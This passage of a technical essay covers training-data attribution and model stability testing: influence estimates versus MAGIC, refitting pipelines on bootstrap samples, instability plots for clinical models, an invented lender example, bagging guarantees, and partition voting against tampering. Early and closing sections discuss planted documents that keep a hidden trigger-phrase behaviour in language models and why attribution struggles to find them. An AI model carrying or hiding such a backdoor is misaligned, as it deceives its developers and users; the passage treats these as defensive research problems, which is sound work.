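By ordinary linear correlation, EK-FAC's predictions account for about 9 percent of the variation in loss between the retrained models, and MAGIC's for about 96 percent. The comparison somewhat disadvantages influence functions, because researchers normally use them to estimate an average over seeds rather than the behaviour of one model. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several recent studies in which influence estimates only weakly predicted what happened when researchers removed or reweighted language models' training examples.

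Attribution can work on larger models too. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to find the tokens that most helped a 7-billion-parameter model answer biology questions with safety implications. After they removed the top 10 percent and retrained, the loss on those questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10 percent at random. They also describe work that traced emergent misalignment to particular training examples. Filtering out those examples reduced the misalignment at least as much as a leading classifier for harmful text did.

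To be accurate, MAGIC needs a training run that the developer can replay exactly, so someone who downloads a finished model can apply it only to their own fine-tuning. Training must also be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training routines are not smooth, although developers can often make them smooth.

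All the methods that Quirke and colleagues compare also assume that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the effects of removing its members. Planted documents violate this assumption. If 500 are present, removing 250 leaves enough to preserve the hidden behaviour, but removing the other 250 eliminates it, and no sum of fixed individual effects can describe both steps. The developer must also choose an output to explain, and would not choose the response to a secret phrase they had never seen.

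Because MAGIC fixes the seed, its estimates also apply only to the model the developer already has, not to one retrained with a new seed. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest finding a document's typical effect by averaging the estimates over several seeds, which requires training the model several times.

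## How to test a model by refitting it on subsets of its data

Few developers can retrain a large language model dozens of times, but a credit score or a clinical risk model may take only seconds to fit. Its developer can measure directly how much another sample would have changed it, in six steps:

1. Write the whole pipeline as a program that runs from the raw data to the final decisions without any human choices.
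2. Set aside test cases that no refit will train on.
3. Choose how to vary the training data, and decide how much change is acceptable.
4. Run the pipeline many times, and save each refit's parameters and its predictions for every test case.
5. Compare the refits with one another and with the original model.
6. Check the results against the limits from step 3, and report them next to the model's accuracy.

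The developer sets the limits before refitting the model because, after seeing a flip rate of 4 percent, they will find it easy to argue that 5 percent is acceptable.

Only the accuracy check needs known outcomes, so the models' predictions can also be compared on cases without them. A lender can include applicants it rejected and recent borrowers whose loans are still running. The comparison can also include invented cases that separate inputs which usually rise together, such as a field with nitrogen but no potassium.

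With more refits, the developer can measure the spread more precisely. If a score follows a bell curve, its true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the figure measured from five refits, but only 0.9 to 1.1 times the figure from 200. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) recommends at least 200 refits for clinical models. Even with 200 refits, only five estimates lie on each side of the middle 95 percent.

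### Repeating every choice in the pipeline

A refit should repeat every step that used the data, including choosing features, filling in missing values and tuning settings. If a developer picks the best 10 of 200 features once, using all the data, and then refits only the coefficients, every refit uses the same 10 features. The test then can't show whether another sample would have led to a different 10. Riley and Collins describe a 1989 study in which Altman and Andersen used the bootstrap on a survival model whose predictors were selected using the data. The resulting ranges for each patient's risk were markedly wider than those calculated from the final model alone.

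Tuning a model's settings can make it less stable. Riley and Collins trained random forests on 752 heart attack patients from the GUSTO-I trial. When they limited each tree to three levels, the refits' risk estimates differed from the original model's by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points under the software's default settings, which allow trees of any depth. The forest was least stable when the software chose the settings from the data. A developer who tunes once and reuses those settings in every refit would miss this instability.

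The same goes for random splits. In another version, the pipeline used 452 of the patients to train the forest and the other 300 to correct its probabilities. The average difference rose from 1.9 to 4.5 points, mainly because the forest had fewer patients to train on. A bootstrap that kept the same split every time would have missed part of the increase.

Some steps are hard to automate, such as an analyst's decision, after looking at a graph, that risk rises with age along a curve. Riley and Collins accept a compromise in such cases. If some choices stay fixed across the refits, the test will probably understate the instability, so the developer should list those choices.

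### Ways to vary the training data

| Training sets | What the refits reveal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation folds | How much the model depends on any one part of the data | Few refits, which share most of their data |
| Random subsets without repeats | How much another sample from the same source would change the model | Each refit has less data than the final model |
| Bootstrap samples | The same, at the full sample size | Repeated rows can mislead the tuning |
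| All sites but one | Whether one hospital, branch or country drives the model | Often too few sites to measure a spread |
| Separate periods | Whether the patterns in the data have changed | Real change and sampling luck look alike |

Random subsets and the bootstrap are the natural choices for the two-part definition, which concerns different data from the same source. The bootstrap keeps the training set at full size, which matters because models trained on less data are usually less stable. But it repeats some rows, so if the pipeline tunes its settings by cross-validation, copies of one loan can end up in both the training and testing parts. The tuning will then favour models that memorise. The developer can prevent this by keeping all copies of a row in the same fold. In small datasets, an outlier repeated three or four times in a sample can also distort the refit.

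Bootstrap refits can also differ as a group from the original model. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained one neural network on GUSTO-I data in the ordinary way and 200 more on bootstrap samples. They counted how many of the ordinary network's predictions were farther from the middle of the refits' predictions than a cutoff that about 5 percent should exceed by chance. On simulated data 6 percent exceeded it, but on GUSTO-I 87 percent did. Perhaps the refits differed because each bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct patients. A developer should check that the original model looks like a typical refit before treating the spread of the refits as sampling error.

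Drawing rows one at a time assumes that they are independent. Patients in the same hospital aren't, because they share doctors, equipment and record-keeping habits, and a new sample might come from different hospitals. Suppose a dataset covers 20 hospitals with 500 patients each, and 2 percent of the variation in outcomes lies between hospitals. The true standard error of the average outcome is then 3.3 times the estimate from a bootstrap that draws single patients. Drawing whole hospitals, with all their patients, avoids this underestimate. The same rule applies when one customer has several loans.

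Refitting a model with one hospital left out at a time shows how much each hospital affects it. Keeping a site for testing only doesn't show this. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick, 2026), for example, trained models to identify causes of death from interviews with relatives in India, Mexico, Tanzania and the Philippines, and tested them all on deaths in Dar es Salaam. The results describe how stable the predictions are for a city the models have not seen, but not how the models would have changed without, say, the Mexican interviews.

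Comparing models trained on separate periods requires a baseline. If a model trained on 2023 data and one trained on 2024 data give different results for 6 percent of applicants, the lender should also mix the two years, draw pairs of random samples of the same size, and train a model on each sample. If the models in these pairs also differ on about 6 percent of applicants, there is no sign that anything changed between the years. If they differ on only 2 percent, something probably did.

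### Correcting for overlap

In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their cases, so the uncorrected spread among the refitted models understates how much the model would change if it were trained on a fresh sample.

For a smooth estimate, such as a regression coefficient, the correction is simple. Suppose the estimate is roughly an average of ten values, one from each part of the data, and each value has variance V. The estimate from all the data then has variance V/10. Leaving out one part gives the average of the other nine, and the refits differ only in which value is missing, so their variance is V/81. The ratio is

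(V/10) / (V/81) = 8.1,

and its square root is 2.85. The developer should therefore multiply the standard deviation across the ten refits by about three. If the coefficient on income has a standard deviation of 0.02 across the folds, its sampling error is about 0.057. With K folds the multiplier is (K − 1)/√K, which is 1.8 for five folds.

The same adjustment appears in the jackknife, which survey statisticians use to estimate sampling error by leaving out one sampling unit at a time. *Weight adjustments for the grouped jackknife variance estimator* gives the standard formula, which multiplies the sum of the squared deviations by (K − 1)/K, whereas an ordinary variance divides it by K − 1.

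For random subsets containing a share f of the data, the multiplier is √(f/(1 − f)), which is 3 for subsets of 90 percent and 2 for 80 percent. For random halves the multiplier is 1, because the overlap between them shrinks the spread exactly as much as their smaller size increases it.

These multipliers fail for models that can change abruptly. Edelhertz and colleagues measured how often a decision tree's predicted cause of death changed when they altered its 6,115 training cases. Removing a single case changed 0.2 percent of predictions on average, while retraining on bootstrap samples changed 31.7 percent. Multiplying the 0.2 percent by about 78, the multiplier here for leaving out one case at a time, gives only 16 percent, half the bootstrap figure. Reporting only the 0.2 percent would make the tree seem far more stable than it is.

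A related problem is that the errors behind cross-validation's ten accuracy scores are correlated, because each case helps to train nine of the models and test the tenth. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the overall score's variance for every data source. All the errors might rise or fall together with another dataset, and a single run of cross-validation gives no information about how much. Formulas that ignore the correlations can greatly underestimate the variance. The theorem doesn't rule out approximations that work well in particular cases, but a developer should not treat the ten scores as independent when deciding whether one model beats another.

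### Separating the seed from the data

For a neural network, the spread across folds also includes variation from the random seed. That variation doesn't shrink when training sets overlap, so multiplying it by three would overstate it. Fixing the seed doesn't remove it, because almost any change to the data can lead training to a different model.

A crossed design separates the two sources. The developer draws D training sets and runs each of them with the same R seeds, which makes D × R refits. For one applicant, let W be the average variance of the scores among refits on the same training set. Let M be the variance of the D average scores, one for each training set. Then

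variance from the seed = W, and variance from the data = M − W/R.

The subtraction is necessary because an average over R seeds still contains some seed variation. Suppose that with 20 training sets and five seeds for each, W is 0.0009 and M is 0.0018. The variance from the data is then 0.00162. The standard deviation is 0.03 from the seed and about 0.04 from the data. Their variances add, so the total standard deviation is about 0.05, the figure for the lender whose scores moved across its cut-off. The estimate for a single applicant can be rough or even negative, so the developer should average W and M over many applicants before subtracting.

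A crossed design takes more compute than the two separate experiments that Miller and Blume ran, but its estimate of seed variation doesn't depend on one training set being typical. Separating seed variation from data variation also helps a developer decide what to do next, because averaging runs with different seeds on the same data reduces only the seed variation.

### Measuring the differences

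The basic measure of how much a coefficient varies is its standard deviation across refits. Multiplying each coefficient by its input's standard deviation puts the coefficients for income in euros and age in years on the same scale. The developer should also count the refits that reverse a coefficient's sign and, separately, those that drop the input. A coefficient close to zero may change sign often without affecting anyone, so the count of sign changes is informative only alongside the coefficient's size.

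The mean absolute change in prediction depends on what the developer compares. Riley and Collins measure how far each refit's predictions are from the original model's, while Matijevic and Yau measure how far a model's predictions are from the median of the refits' predictions. A developer can also compare refits in pairs. If the refits' scores follow a bell curve around the original score with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average distance from the original is 0.040 and the average distance between two refits is 0.056. A reader who doesn't know which comparison was used could think these two figures describe models that differ in stability.

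For decisions, if k out of B refits approve an applicant, the share of pairs that disagree is

2k(B − k) / (B(B − 1)).

With 30 approvals in 100 refits, this flip rate is 42 percent. Riley and Collins instead use the share of refits that disagree with the original model, which they call the classification instability index. For this applicant, the index is 30 percent if the original model refused the loan and 70 percent if it approved it. The index shows how well the refits support the current decision, whereas the flip rate estimates how often two future retrainings would disagree.

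The developer can compare two refits' lists of most important features with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Two top-five lists with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67. The index needs a baseline, because two top-five lists drawn at random from only ten features would share 2.5 on average. Low overlap may be harmless if the candidate features are highly correlated.

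A model's average prediction can stay about the same across refits while its predictions for individuals change a lot. Riley and Collins simulated 1,000 models, each trained on a different sample of 100 people from a population in which half had the outcome. In 95 percent of the models, the average predicted risk was between 42 and 58 percent. But for one person whose true risk was about 50 percent, the estimates ranged from 14 to 85 percent. They recommend checking the stability of the average risk, the whole distribution of risks, and the predictions for subgroups and individuals. In a model of heart attack deaths, for example, refitting changed women's estimates by an average of 2.7 percentage points and men's by 1.7, perhaps because the women's predicted risks were slightly higher.

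A limit on the maximum flip rate has the opposite weakness, because it would reject nearly every model. Almost any model has someone very close to its cut-off. In an artificial dataset that Edelhertz and colleagues built to contain many ambiguous cases, refits disagreed with the original model 27.5 percent of the time on average, but 96 percent of the time for the worst case. The share of cases with a flip rate above, say, 20 percent is more useful.

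### Instability plots for clinical models

Riley and Collins turned these comparisons into plots that doctors and reviewers can read. They refit the pipeline on bootstrap samples and use each refit to estimate the risk of every patient in the original data. In the prediction instability plot, the horizontal axis shows a patient's estimated risk under the original model and the vertical axis shows their estimated risk under each refit, so each patient appears as a column of dots. If all the refits agreed with the original, every dot would lie on the diagonal. Two smoothed lines can mark the middle 95 percent of the dots.

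One study used refitting to test a regression model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, first with all 40,830 GUSTO-I patients and then with only 300. With the full data, the refits' predictions differed from the original model's by 0.27 percentage points on average, and the average difference for any one patient was no more than about 2 points. With 300 patients, of whom 21 had died, the overall average was 3 points and the highest average for one patient was 17. Three points is a large difference when only about 7 percent of the patients died. One patient with an original risk of 50 percent got estimates from 10 to 80 percent.

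The band between the two lines shows only how much the method's estimate depends on the sample. It is not a confidence interval for the patient's true risk, so a narrow band can still miss that risk.

Another plot shows a calibration curve for each refit, which compares predicted risks with observed ones. If the curves vary widely, the original model's good fit may be luck. The classification instability plot shows each patient's index against the original model's predicted risk. A peak at the cut-off is normal, but high values far from it are a sign that even clear-cut decisions depend on the sample.

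Whether a wide range of estimates across refits matters depends on where the cut-off is. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* reports that a child with a predicted risk of 20 percent had estimates between 10 and 30 percent across refits. The cut-off for high risk was 8 percent, so the child stayed in the high-risk group throughout.

One drawback of the plots is that each patient is in about 63 percent of the bootstrap samples, and a flexible model may predict differently for patients it has trained on. If there is enough data, using separate test patients avoids this overlap.

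### An invented example

In this invented example, a lender has 2,500 past loans. It sets aside 1,000 as test cases and trains a logistic regression on the other 1,500. The training procedure always uses income, missed payments, total debt and credit card debt as inputs, and picks three more from 15 candidates by cross-validation. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 0.50.

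Before refitting, the lender sets three limits. The standard deviation of accuracy must not exceed one percentage point. Any input the lender cites in refusal letters must keep its sign in at least 95 percent of refits. The flip rate must not exceed 3 percent, because the lender's loan officers disagree about roughly 3 percent of files.

The lender draws 200 bootstrap samples and runs the pipeline on each with five seeds. Each of the 1,000 refits takes two seconds, so the test takes about half an hour. The seed affects only the splits that the pipeline uses to pick the three extra inputs.

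| Measure | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% on average, standard deviation 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Same sign: income, missed payments | 100% of refits | 95% |
| Same sign: total debt | 97% of refits | 95% |
| Same sign: card debt | 73% of refits | 95% |
| Flip rate between different samples | 4.5% | 3% |
| Flip rate between seeds on the same sample | 0.8% | None set |

Accuracy passes easily, but the other results can't be inferred from it. The coefficients on total debt and card debt average −0.38 and −0.12 after scaling, each with a standard deviation of 0.20. Their sum averages −0.50, with a standard deviation of only 0.06. The two inputs have a correlation of 0.95, so, as with the wheat grower's fertilisers, we can't tell from the data which of them matters. The lender should not tell applicants that their card debt counted against them. Total debt meets the limit on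 its own, but its coefficient varies for the same reason, so the letters should refer to the applicant's debts as a whole.

The pipeline picks all three of the original model's extra inputs in 19 percent of refits, and two of the three in another 52 percent. The lender therefore shouldn't present those inputs as discoveries about its customers.

The decisions are less stable than their limit allows. On average, two refits on different samples give different decisions for 45 of the 1,000 test applicants, and 97 applicants have a flip rate above 20 percent. One of these 97 has a score of 0.53 under the original model, and the middle 95 percent of the refits' scores range from 0.45 to 0.61. Since 227 of the 1,000 refits would refuse this applicant, two refits give different decisions 35 percent of the time.

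Most of the variation comes from the data, so fixing the seed would reduce it only a little. Scores become steadier roughly in proportion to the square root of the sample size, and the lender would need about 3,400 training loans to bring the flip rate down to 3 percent. Until then, it could send borderline applicants to a loan officer. It should not pick the refit with the highest test accuracy, because differences of half a point between refits are mostly due to chance. It also should not raise the limit to 5 percent after seeing the result.

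### What refitting cannot certify

The lender can report that two refits disagreed about 4.5 percent of applicants. It might also want a guarantee that its training procedure is stable, without having to assume anything about the data or the training program. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, proved that refits can hardly ever provide one at the full sample size. They call a procedure (ε, δ)-stable if

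P( |fₙ(x) − fₙ₋₁(x)| > ε ) ≤ δ,

where fₙ is the model trained on n examples, fₙ₋₁ is the model trained with the same seed on all but one of them, and x is a new case. In words, removing one example rarely changes a prediction by more than ε. A valid test may wrongly certify an unstable procedure with probability at most α.

One valid test splits the data into separate sets of n examples, trains on each set with and without one example, and counts how often the prediction for a new case changes by more than ε. Suppose δ, the highest acceptable probability of such a change, and α, the highest acceptable probability of passing an unstable procedure, are both 10 percent. Then 22 sets without such a change are enough, because an unstable procedure would pass with probability below 0.9²², or just under 10 percent. A lender with 10,000 loans can therefore certify its procedure for training sets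 of about 450 loans.

The lender has only enough data for one training set of 10,000 loans. Kim and Barber show that in this case no valid test can certify a procedure as stable with probability above α/(1 − δ), or 11 percent, even if the procedure is perfectly stable. Bootstrapping the same loans thousands of times doesn't raise this limit.

To see why, imagine a training program that behaves normally unless the file contains a loan of exactly 7,313.42 euros, in which case removing any row changes all the predictions. Suppose slightly more than 10 percent of files contain such a loan, so the program is unstable. For the other files, nearly 90 percent of the total, every refit looks exactly like a refit by a stable program, since the tester has no reason to try that amount. A test that certifies the stable program with probability p will therefore certify this one with probability nearly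 0.9p. That probability must not exceed 10 percent, so p can be at most about 11 percent. Knowing that the program always returns a linear model hardly helps, because the problem is in the training program and not in the models it returns.

This proof applies only to data with infinitely many possible values. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends the result to categorical data and to limited computing power. With the same δ and α, a developer who has enough computing power for only five full-size training runs can certify a perfectly stable procedure at most 17 percent of the time, however much data is available. When data are scarce, only a nearly exhaustive search through the possible values can make up for the shortage. Such a search is rarely practical, because even a form with 30 yes-or-no questions has about a billion possible sets of answers.

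The theorems rule out guarantees without assumptions, but developers usually apply a much lower standard. Someone who fits an ordinary logistic regression can read the code to confirm that it has no special rule for one loan amount. Ridge regression already has a proven stability bound. Luo and Barber suggest studying partly understood pipelines, such as a complex program that builds features for a simple regression. They also suggest weaker forms of stability that might be easier to test, including one that depends on the data at hand.

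### Cost and the choice of limits

Miller and Blume list the computation needed for retraining as a limitation of their method. If a pipeline takes a day to run, 200 refits take 200 days of computing. The 200 networks that Matijevic and Yau trained on each dataset had only two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units. A developer with a larger model can run fewer refits and accept a less precise estimate. Five refits are often enough to find a serious problem, since a lender that finds a flip rate of 15 percent doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 12 or 18. But five are too few to show that a model meets a limit of 3 percent. Refitting on much smaller samples saves time but makes most models look less stable than they are.

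There is no agreed basis for setting these limits. Miller and Blume end with a list of questions for developers, such as whether instability is concentrated in particular groups of patients, but do not specify how much instability is acceptable. Riley and Collins argue that the acceptable amount depends on how the model is used. For patients who may develop another blood clot, doctors may act on predicted risks between about 3 and 20 percent, so stability matters most in that range. A model can also improve a population's average health even if its estimates for individuals are unstable.

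A developer can base the limit on changed decisions on the harm a change would do, or on how often human experts disagree about the same cases. The hypothetical lender used human disagreement, which is easy to explain to customers and staff. But this limit is too lenient when the experts are inconsistent. If the loan officers had disagreed about 20 percent of files, a model that reversed one decision in six at each retraining would have passed.

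## Ways to make a model more stable, and their costs

The lender whose refits disagreed about 4.5 percent of applicants needs to get below its limit of 3 percent. The simplest way is to collect data on more loans, about 3,400 instead of 1,500. More data does less to reduce variation from the random seed, as Miller and Blume found with their networks. The extra data must also represent the lender's own applicants. If the lender buys another bank's records, its refits may agree more, but about customers it doesn't serve.

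### Penalties and simpler models

Regularisation makes a model more stable without new data by adding a penalty to the loss that keeps the parameters close to zero. Each refit then depends less on its particular training sample. In ridge regression, the proven stability bound comes from this penalty. But the penalty also makes the parameters too small on average, and this error is largest where data are scarce.

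Suppose 80 percent of the lender's borrowers repay, but only 60 percent do in one farming district, which accounts for 100 of its 10,000 loans. The lender predicts 80 percent for everyone, plus an adjustment a for the district. It chooses a by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty of Λa². With m loans from the district, the best adjustment is

a = observed gap × m / (m + Λ).

With Λ = 900, the model applies only a tenth of the observed gap. The adjustment's standard deviation across refits falls from about 5 percentage points to half a point. But the model predicts that 78 percent of the district's borrowers will repay, and that prediction will be wrong by nearly the same amount in every refit. The lender is unlikely to notice, because the average squared error over all its loans rises by only about 0.0003.

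If the district's true repayment rate were 78 percent, the same penalty would improve the predictions, because most of the gap in any one sample would be noise. A developer judging a penalty should therefore check the errors in each small group as well as stability and overall accuracy.

Simpler models have fewer ways to fit the coincidences in a sample. Riley and Collins's random forests became much more stable when each tree was limited to three levels. But a model that is too simple misses real patterns, even with more data.

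### Bagging and its guarantee

Bagging trains a model on each of many random subsets (bags) of the training data and averages the predictions. The average varies less than the individual predictions do. Each training example is also missing from some of the bags, which limits its effect on the average.

Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, prove a limit on this effect for any training method whose predictions lie in a bounded range. Their definition of stability has two numbers, ε and δ. A procedure is stable if, for every training set of n examples and every new case, at most a share δ of the examples would change the prediction by more than ε if someone removed them one at a time. Suppose that predictions lie between 0 and 1 and that each example enters each bag independently with probability p. The average over all possible bags is then stable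 whenever

δε² ≥ p / (4n(1 − p)).

With 10,000 loans and p = 0.5, at most 100 loans can each change an applicant's score by more than 0.05, and at most 25 can change it by more than 0.1.

To see why, let Y be the prediction from a randomly chosen bag. Removing an example leaves only the bags without it, which changes the average prediction by the covariance between Y and the example's presence, divided by 1 − p. The examples enter the bags independently, so the squares of their correlations with Y add up to at most 1. Y lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4. The squared changes from all n removals therefore add up to at most p/(4(1 − p)), which is 1/4 when p is 0.5. In that case, at most 100 of the examples can each change the average by 0.05 or more.

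The stability guarantee for bagging needs no assumptions about where the data came from or how the base method works. Kim and Barber showed that one can hardly ever certify an unknown procedure as stable by refitting it, but a developer can bag the same procedure and know that the average is stable. Soloff and colleagues also show that nobody can improve the guarantee by more than a constant factor without further assumptions.

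The guarantee still allows a few examples to have a large effect on the average. Suppose the base method predicts 1 for anyone in its training set and 0 for everyone else. If half the bags contain a given person, the average prediction for that person is 0.5, and it drops to 0 when their record is removed. In general, removing one example can change the average by as much as p, the fraction of bags that contain it.

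The formula also assumes an average over every possible bag. The theorem's guarantee is weaker for a limited number of random bags. The lender would need about 4,800 bags to ensure that at most 2 percent of removals change a score by more than 0.1. The theorem covers the removal of only one example, whereas a fresh sample replaces all of them. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the theorem to the removal of several examples.

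### Bagging nine classifiers

Edelhertz and colleagues tested bagging on their data from interviews about causes of death. Nine types of classifier assigned each of 1,726 deaths in Dar es Salaam to one of five groups of causes, such as cancers or infectious diseases. Every bagged version combined 500 models, each trained on half of the data. The table compares ordinary and bagged versions of six of the classifiers. Instability is the share of predictions that changed when one training case was missing. The table gives this share first on average and then for the least stable death.

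| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary / bagged | Average instability, ordinary / bagged | Highest instability, ordinary / bagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 58.1% / 59.0% | 15.5% / 1.1% | 98.6% / 90.8% |
| Gradient boosting | 54.2% / 56.8% | 15.9% / 0.3% | 100% / 82.6% |
| Decision tree | 56.8% / 54.7% | 0.2% / 1.3% | 15.8% / 91.4% |
| Heavily regularised tree | 41.4% / 49.9% | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.4% / 79.4% |
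| Logistic regression | 59.3% / 60.4% | 0.1% / 0.5% | 21.0% / 72.0% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 64.5% / 64.6% | 0.1% / 0.5% | 28.0% / 95.8% |

Bagging made the neural network and gradient boosting far more stable and slightly more accurate. The other seven classifiers were already stable when one training case was removed, and bagging made all of them slightly less stable because the bags are chosen at random. When Edelhertz and colleagues compared two bagged versions of the same classifier without removing any training cases, they found almost the same instability. Using 2,500 bags instead of 500 didn't help with the death whose predicted cause was least stable, because its two leading causes were nearly tied and even a little noise could change which one came first.

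When bootstrap samples replaced the whole training set, bagging cut the decision tree's average instability from 31.7 to 12.5 percent. This test is closer to the two-part definition than the one-case test is, so the small loss in the one-case test matters less. Bagging made almost no difference to linear discriminant analysis under the bootstrap.

Stability alone is a poor reason to choose a model. The heavily regularised tree was almost perfectly stable when one case was missing, but it was wrong about 59 percent of the deaths. Linear discriminant analysis was nearly as stable in that test and was the most accurate of the nine. Trying a few simple models first may therefore save a developer from having to run 500.

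Edelhertz and colleagues also tried averaging decision trees that were all trained on the full data and almost equally accurate. On credit data, this cut instability from 4.1 to 0.5 percent when 1,000 of the 7,844 training cases were missing, the same as ordinary bagging. The method works only if the trees disagree enough, and so far developers can list all the almost equally accurate models for only a few types of model.

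### Giving more than one answer

A classifier can also return several classes when the leading ones have similar probabilities. Edelhertz and colleagues tested one such rule, the inflated argmax, which has a tolerance ε. If only two classes are in contention, it returns both when their probabilities differ by less than ε/√2, or about 3.5 percentage points when ε = 0.05.

Adding this rule to the bagged neural network reduced instability to almost zero on average and to 2.2 percent for the least stable death. The network returned an average of 1.06 causes per death. It gave the right cause as its only answer for 57.0 percent of deaths, down from 59.0, but its answers included the right cause for 61.0 percent.

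Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, which counts a change from "cancer" to "cancer or infection" as no change. Under a measure that penalises such changes, average instability was 1.2 percent with the rule and 1.1 percent without it. The rule still reduced the instability of the least stable death from 91 to 49 percent.

### One network trained to agree with 200 others

A hospital may want the stability of an ensemble but prefer to run and explain a single model. Matijevic and Yau first train 200 networks on bootstrap samples. They then train one more network on the original data, with a penalty for disagreeing with the 200:

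ordinary loss + λ × average of | log f_b(x) − log f_θ(x) |.

Here f_θ(x) is the new network's estimated risk for patient x, f_b(x) is one bootstrap network's estimate, and the average is over patients and bootstrap networks. A larger λ brings the new network's predictions closer to the ensemble's.

They tested the method on simulated patients and three medical datasets: GUSTO-I, the Framingham study of heart disease, and SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill hospital patients. The table shows the average distance, in percentage points, between a network's predictions and the median prediction of all 200 networks.

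| Data | Ordinary network | Network with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| GUSTO-I | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Framingham | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| SUPPORT | 9.2 | 7.1 |

The ensemble, which averages the 200 networks, had the smallest distance on every dataset. All three approaches ranked patients by risk about equally well.

This is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because the penalty trains the network to match the same 200 networks that the test compares it with, and the ensemble is the average of those 200. The median of the 200 also changes when the sample changes, so a direct test would repeat the whole procedure on new samples and compare the resulting networks.

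Matijevic and Yau's main argument for the single network is that it is easier to interpret. They measured each input's contribution to a prediction with Shapley values, a method for dividing a result among the factors behind it. In one of the Framingham networks, the two blood pressure measurements were the most important inputs, while in some others they ranked at the bottom. A single network gives a doctor one ranking, but an ensemble can too. Shapley values are additive, so averaging them over the ensemble's members gives an exact breakdown of its average prediction. The single network's ranking may also be as arbitrary as the split between the wheat grower's two fertilisers. In practice, the single network has the advantage of needing less computation to run, although training it takes slightly more than training the ensemble.

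### Staying close to the previous version

Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*, address models that developers retrain as new data arrive. For each update, they train many candidates and consider only those whose loss is within a tolerance α of the lowest. From these they pick the sequence f₁, …, f_B that minimises the total change,

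d(f₁, f₂) + … + d(f_{B−1}, f_B),

where d is a distance between two models. They compared this with choosing the best-scoring candidate at every update, using hospital records, school yearbook photographs and news headlines, and four types of model. On average, they report, a 2 percent loss of predictive power brought a 30 percent gain in stability.

The gain in stability is the percentage reduction in total distance. Depending on the model, the distance d compares coefficients, the paths through decision trees, or the importance of each input. For neural networks, it compares the singular values of the weight matrices, which describe how strongly each layer stretches its inputs. These distances don't measure the flip rate. For example, if a developer reverses the sign of every weight and constant in a network's last layer, the network's scores change sign but the singular values stay the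 same.

Predictive power means accuracy on later data. For the hospital records, it is the AUC, the chance that the model predicts a higher risk for a patient who died than for one who survived. With a tolerance of 10 percent, models lost an average of 1.9 percent of their predictive power and gained an average of 31 percent in stability. One of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the neural network on hospital records, lost 15 percent of its predictive power, which accounts for most of the average loss. Without it, the average loss was 0.7 percent and the average gain was 26 percent, and these figures better represent the typical case.

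The hospital data cover 168,815 patients of a large system in Connecticut, and the models predict death or discharge to hospice care. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a deployment in the hospital's production pipeline, but their results come from tests on past records and don't show whether doctors trusted the steadier models more or whether patients did better. For boosted trees, which the hospital uses, the method reduced the distance between successive versions by 23 percent with no loss of AUC, at a tolerance of 1 percent. Measured with Shapley values instead, the average difference between versions fell by only about 6 percent. Developers who adopt the method should therefore choose the distance carefully, and use changes in predictions if those are what matter to patients.

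### Training for the hardest part of the data

Developers usually split their data at random into a part for training and a part for choosing settings. Bertsimas and Paskov (2020), in *Stable Regression*, instead look for a model that does well on the hardest possible training part. If that part contains k of the n cases, they minimise

the largest value of z₁ℓ₁ + … + zₙℓₙ, where each zᵢ is 0 or 1 and exactly k of them are 1.

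Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on case i. The hardest part for a given model is the k cases with the largest losses. If k is 70 percent of the data, training ignores the 30 percent that the model already predicts best. In *Stable Machine Learning*, Paskov (2022) describes the aim as learning what all training sets of a given size have in common.

Bertsimas and Paskov report lower prediction errors than with random splits and, by a smaller margin, than with cross-validation. In *Stable Classification*, Bertsimas, Dunn and Paskov (2022) extended the method to classifiers and refitted each one on 100 bootstrap samples from each of 30 datasets. The benefit depended on the classifier. For support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes, average accuracy rose from 77.9 to 81.3 percent and the average variance of the predictions fell by about half. For logistic regression,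 the variance fell by 14 percent, but accuracy also fell, from 67.1 to 66.3 percent. The results for random forests hardly changed.

The method protects only large groups. The farming district makes up 1 percent of the lender's loans, so even if all the district's loans are among the hardest 70 percent, they are only 1.4 percent of the cases that count. Mislabelled cases also tend to have large losses, so they nearly always count.

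### Limiting the effect of tampering

In bagging, one example can influence many models in the ensemble. A developer who worries about tampering can instead divide the data into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote. If an attacker alters one example without moving it to another part, only one model changes, so at most one vote changes. This holds only if each model's training uses a fixed seed and doesn't depend on the other parts.

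Suppose the lender divides its 10,000 loans into 50 parts and trains one model on each, and 38 models vote to approve an applicant while 12 vote to refuse. Altering 12 loans can change at most 12 votes, which would still leave 26 votes to approve and 24 to refuse. The lender can therefore prove that no change to 12 or fewer loans would have reversed this decision. With a votes for the winning decision and b for the other, the guarantee covers up to (a − b − 1)/2 altered loans, rounded down.

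The proof holds however clever the attacker is, but each model now learns from only 200 loans. Each part contains about two loans from the farming district, so no model can learn that borrowers there repay less often. More parts allow stronger guarantees but leave each model with even less data. For an applicant with a vote of 26 to 24, the guarantee doesn't cover even two altered loans. To guarantee that 250 planted documents can't change a language model's answer, a developer would need that answer to win by more than 500 votes. This would require more than 500 language models, each trained on less than 0.2 percent of the text.

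### Leaving unstable cases to a person

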